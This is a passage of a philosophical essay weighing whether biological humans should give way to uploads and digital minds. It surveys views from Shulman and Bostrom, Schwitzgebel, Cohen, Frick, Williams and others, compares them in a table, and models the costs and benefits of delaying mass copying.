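This is highest when the human share, x, is 1/(1 + k). If k is 10,000, humans should get about 0.01 per cent. If a logarithm replaces the square root, they should get half, however large k is. The result therefore depends heavily on which curve is used and how the groups are defined. If uploads count as part of the human group, biological humans have no separate share.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claim that one digital mind might benefit more than a human from the same resources with the claim that many digital minds might outweigh a human only when their benefits are added together. The second claim would apply to most uploads, since each would be an ordinary person with ordinary needs. Someone who denies that many small benefits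 can justify taking a person's home could therefore treat every upload as an equal and still let biological humans keep their homes.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue for this kind of equality. They think that one being deserves more consideration than another only if the two differ psychologically or socially, so a mind with our thoughts, feelings and relationships deserves what we deserve, whatever it runs on. They also argue that if no single replacement reduces a person's rights, someone whose whole brain has gradually become artificial still has them all, provided that each step preserves consciousness.

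Schwitzgebel and Garza consider whether a mind's creator might have special rights over it. In their example, an owner who spends $10 a month maintaining a conscious robot might buy a magazine subscription instead, and tell the robot to be grateful for the two years it has had. They compare this to parents who kill their nine-year-old son to afford a boat. They conclude that creators owe such minds more than they owe human strangers, because creators are responsible for the minds' existence and often for their capacity to be happy.

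Equal moral standing for uploads doesn't by itself support replacing humans. It determines how people should treat existing uploads, but gives them no reason to create 990 billion more. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Agar even argues that we have a reason not to create beings whose claims would override ours.

Numbers can still make equal treatment very demanding. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, start from the common view that a being matters in proportion to how much pleasure and pain it can feel. There are about 10^19 insects. If each can feel a millionth as much as a human, together they matter as much as

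10^19 × 10^(−6) = 10^13 humans

This is ten trillion, or 1,250 times the present population. They also imagine a modest human population working as janitors on a planet covered in server farms. There is a 1 per cent chance that the servers contain a hundred trillion blissful minds. The expected number of minds is therefore a trillion, so someone who only multiplied chances by numbers would accept the arrangement.

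Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether people should accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them. But they find it suspiciously convenient to claim that humans are just above a threshold that gives them priority over animals, while no higher threshold could give another being priority over humans. Uploads challenge this claim more than insects do, because uploads would have every mental ability people usually cite to explain why humans matter.

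### Reasons to keep humanity

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, as a town might love its crooked medieval bridge and refuse to swap it for a finer one. They can also value something because of their own relation to it, as parents value their children. Cohen added that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.

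Anyone with this attitude can grant that artificial minds would have better lives and still refuse to make way for them. Cohen accepted that people who hold it sometimes give up value they could have had. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book containing the essay, notes that his bias is not absolute, so a big enough improvement could outweigh it. Shiller could reply that a permanent utopia would be a big enough improvement.

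How long this bias would protect humanity depends on the reason for it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on the pain of losing things we are attached to. If so, the bias would protect humans only while somebody was attached to them, and people who had grown up among digital friends might be less attached. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that historical significance, which a replacement lacks, can explain many of Cohen's examples. That reason would not fade in the same way. Biological humans built the first cities and wrote the first books, and no designed mind could take over that history, though uploads would have some claim to share it.

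Cohen's attitude is also compatible with a good deal of change. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, develop his remarks into an argument about improving humans. Improving a person, unlike replacing them, preserves the person who is valued, so someone with Cohen's bias could welcome better eyesight and even gradual uploading but refuse to be succeeded by strangers.

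Valuing humanity as a whole leads to a similar position. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that more happy people would live. The other is that humanity is valuable in itself, as a great work of art is, and that keeping it going is the right response to that value. The first reason supports Shiller's view, since artificial minds could add more happy lives, but the second supports it only if those minds are part of humanity. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Frick with Cohen because both treat humanity as something to conserve. *‘Humanity’*, an essay on the meaning of the word, points out that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival would consist of. If shared memories and institutions are enough, humanity might survive through uploads.

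Samuel Scheffler argues that people alive now depend on there being people after them. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he writes that humanity's imminent disappearance would threaten our ability to lead "value-laden lives" more than our own deaths do. Someone who knew the world would end soon after they died might see little point in starting a long research project.

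Digital successors could preserve the point of some projects but not others. A mathematician could leave an unfinished proof to an upload or even an artificial mind, but a doctor looking for a cure for malaria would find the work pointless if nobody would be able to catch the disease. Scheffler's argument is therefore a strong objection to sudden extinction, but a weaker one to a slow transition in which people can choose projects that their successors will want to continue.

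Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our species in a 2006 essay. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought that a human who helped them would have misunderstood the situation, and that we could reasonably ask that person which side they were on. We don't have to believe that humans are the most important beings to put them first, just as a parent doesn't have to believe that their child is the best in the school.

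Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own race or sex. Shulman and Bostrom take the comparison seriously, because people have used similar loyalties to justify terrible oppression. They allow that very different minds might deserve different treatment, but say this doesn't excuse discrimination against emulations, whose minds closely resemble ours. A loyalty based on shared social life would also include digital colleagues and friends. Williams's argument is much more persuasive as a reason not to help abolish ourselves than as a reason to treat an uploaded neighbour badly.

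The philosopher Toby Handfield expects these loyalties to clash eventually with impartial morality. He argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, while impartial reasons will probably eventually favour extinction, so our descendants could face a tragic choice. But if the last generations have few attachments left, as could happen after a long voluntary decline, the choice might be easier than he suggests.

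In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Charles Rubin disputes the claim that our successors would be better than us, arguing against Moravec, Kurzweil and others who welcome the end of biological humanity. He argues that people want endless life and perfect health because their bodies fail, and that machines without such bodies would have no reason to share our idea of a good life. In his view, we can no more judge whether these successors would be an improvement than a lemur could have judged human civilisation. He also thinks that love and courage are inseparable from being mortal, and recalls a Jewish story about a pious carter who is offered his heart's desire in the next world and asks to go on being a carter.

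Rubin's doubts are a good reply to anyone who claims that a more intelligent world is always a better one. They are a weaker reply to Shiller, who assumes that engineers could choose minds that love and care for one another. They also apply less to the first uploads, who would still want what we want, than to uploads whose values had drifted for centuries.

### If a few humans remained

Most of these objections are to the extinction of biological humans, which the forecast doesn't require. Many of them would be much weaker if even ten million biological humans remained.

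If some biological humans remained, Frick's reason to preserve humanity would hardly count against the change. Scheffler's doctor would still have patients, and Rubin's carter could remain a carter among people who were born, grew old and died. Shiller wouldn't object either, since he allows for small human communities. Williams's loyalty would require others to treat these people fairly, but it wouldn't obviously require there to be more of them.

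Someone with Cohen's attitude would still find much to regret. With only ten million people, today's 7,000 languages would average about 1,400 speakers each, and most cities would be empty. But these are losses of particular places and ways of life, and people could reduce them by choosing what to keep.

A small population needs few resources, which also supports Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to reserve 0.01 per cent of resources for humans. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything.

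### Changing one feature at a time

Torres (2025) divides views about human extinction into three kinds in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is also a loss in itself. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humanity.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns in effect holds an equivalence view. The blog post *Extinction* (2023) quotes the abstract of her 2017 paper, which considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause psychological trauma. Contractualists ask whether people could justify an action to everyone it affects, and people who never exist cannot object. She argues that only the last two reasons count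 for contractualists.

A hypothetical world of 100 million biological humans and 9.9 billion digital minds can show where these views disagree. Everyone in it is conscious and equally happy, the digital minds have kept human languages and customs, and nobody was forced to upload. The table shows what changing one feature would do.

| View | People are forced to upload | Digital minds feel nothing | Digital minds abandon human culture | Biological humans die out by choice |
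|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Bad if it causes suffering | 99% of the value is lost | No loss in itself | 1% of the value is lost |
| Contractualism | The clearest wrong | Wrong if people uploaded expecting to live | Not wrong in itself | Not wrong in itself |
| Keeping what exists (Cohen) | An additional wrong | Great loss | Great loss | Great loss |
| Humanity's own value (Frick) | An additional wrong | Great loss | Probably a great loss | Depends on whether uploads are humanity |
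| Loyalty to humans (Williams) | Betrayal | Great loss if uploads count as human | Weaker reasons for loyalty to them | Great loss |

Consciousness matters greatly on most of these views, so people who agree on little else worry about a world full of philosophical zombies. They disagree more about whether continuity with human culture matters. Cohen would mind if digital minds forgot every human language, but someone who cares only about total welfare wouldn't.

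The line between chosen and forced replacement is also less clear than it appears in the table. A biological family might upload because rising land prices had left it unable to afford food. No one would have forced the family to upload, but few contractualists would call this a free choice. A nominally voluntary gradual replacement could include millions of such cases.

Whether humans become a small share of the population or go extinct matters most to people who want to conserve humanity. On the total welfare view, the deaths of the last 100 million humans would remove only 1 per cent of total value, and less if digital minds were happier than humans. Someone who is unsure which view is right therefore has a strong reason to keep a biological population, because doing so sacrifices little on the total welfare view and prevents a great loss on others.

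### The case for delay

Humanity could also recover more easily from a small population than from extinction. At 1 per cent growth a year, 100 million people could become 10 billion again in about 460 years. If no biological humans were left, digital minds might still grow them from stored cells, but the children would have no biological parents to teach them how to live.

Delay gives people time to find out whether uploads are conscious and which changes they would regret. Suppose a good digital future would be equally valuable in each of its T years, and that waiting d years means losing d of them. If waiting also reduces the chance of an irreversible mistake by q, and such a mistake would destroy all of that value, then waiting is worthwhile when

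q > d / T

A century's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points for a future of a million years, or by more than 10 percentage points for a future of 1,000 years. People who expect a very long future should therefore be patient, even if they are enthusiastic about digital minds.

People alive today would pay much more for the delay. About 60 million people die each year, and uploading might have saved some of them. Take the 40 per cent chance of survival from Maria's case, and suppose that half of dying people would agree to a scan. The average number saved is then

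60 million × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12 million a year

On these assumptions, a ten-year delay would cause 120 million deaths. This estimate applies only once uploading works and is cheap enough for everyone, which could be decades after the first upload. People who care mainly about existing people should take these deaths very seriously, although they have little reason to hurry the creation of new minds.

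Most of that harm comes from delaying uploading, and hardly any from delaying copying. Governments could let dying people upload once while banning copies, which would lower the biological share only slowly. During a delay, people could also have their brains preserved in case uploading is allowed later. That would save them only if preserved brains contain enough information, which many neuroscientists doubt.

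Shulman and Bostrom consider what to do when unsure about the value of creating new people. Some ways of handling that uncertainty favour giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, even if they probably don't matter that much, because the possible gain is so large. They find it more plausible to set aside some resources for existing humans, even if that is probably not the best use of them. They also note that many views put great weight on not creating minds with terrible lives. This strengthens the case for waiting before anyone makes billions of copies of a mind, since any mistake in the original could be repeated in every copy.

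A delay is useful only if people learn something from it. They could learn a lot about copying errors from a century of tests on animals and a few volunteers, but might be no closer to knowing whether the copies are conscious. If one country secretly copied its own citizens during the delay, the countries that waited would have given up any influence over which minds were uploaded first. The better plan is to delay mass copying for a fixed period, with agreed experiments and a date for reviewing the ban, and to let people who are dying decide for themselves whether to be uploaded.
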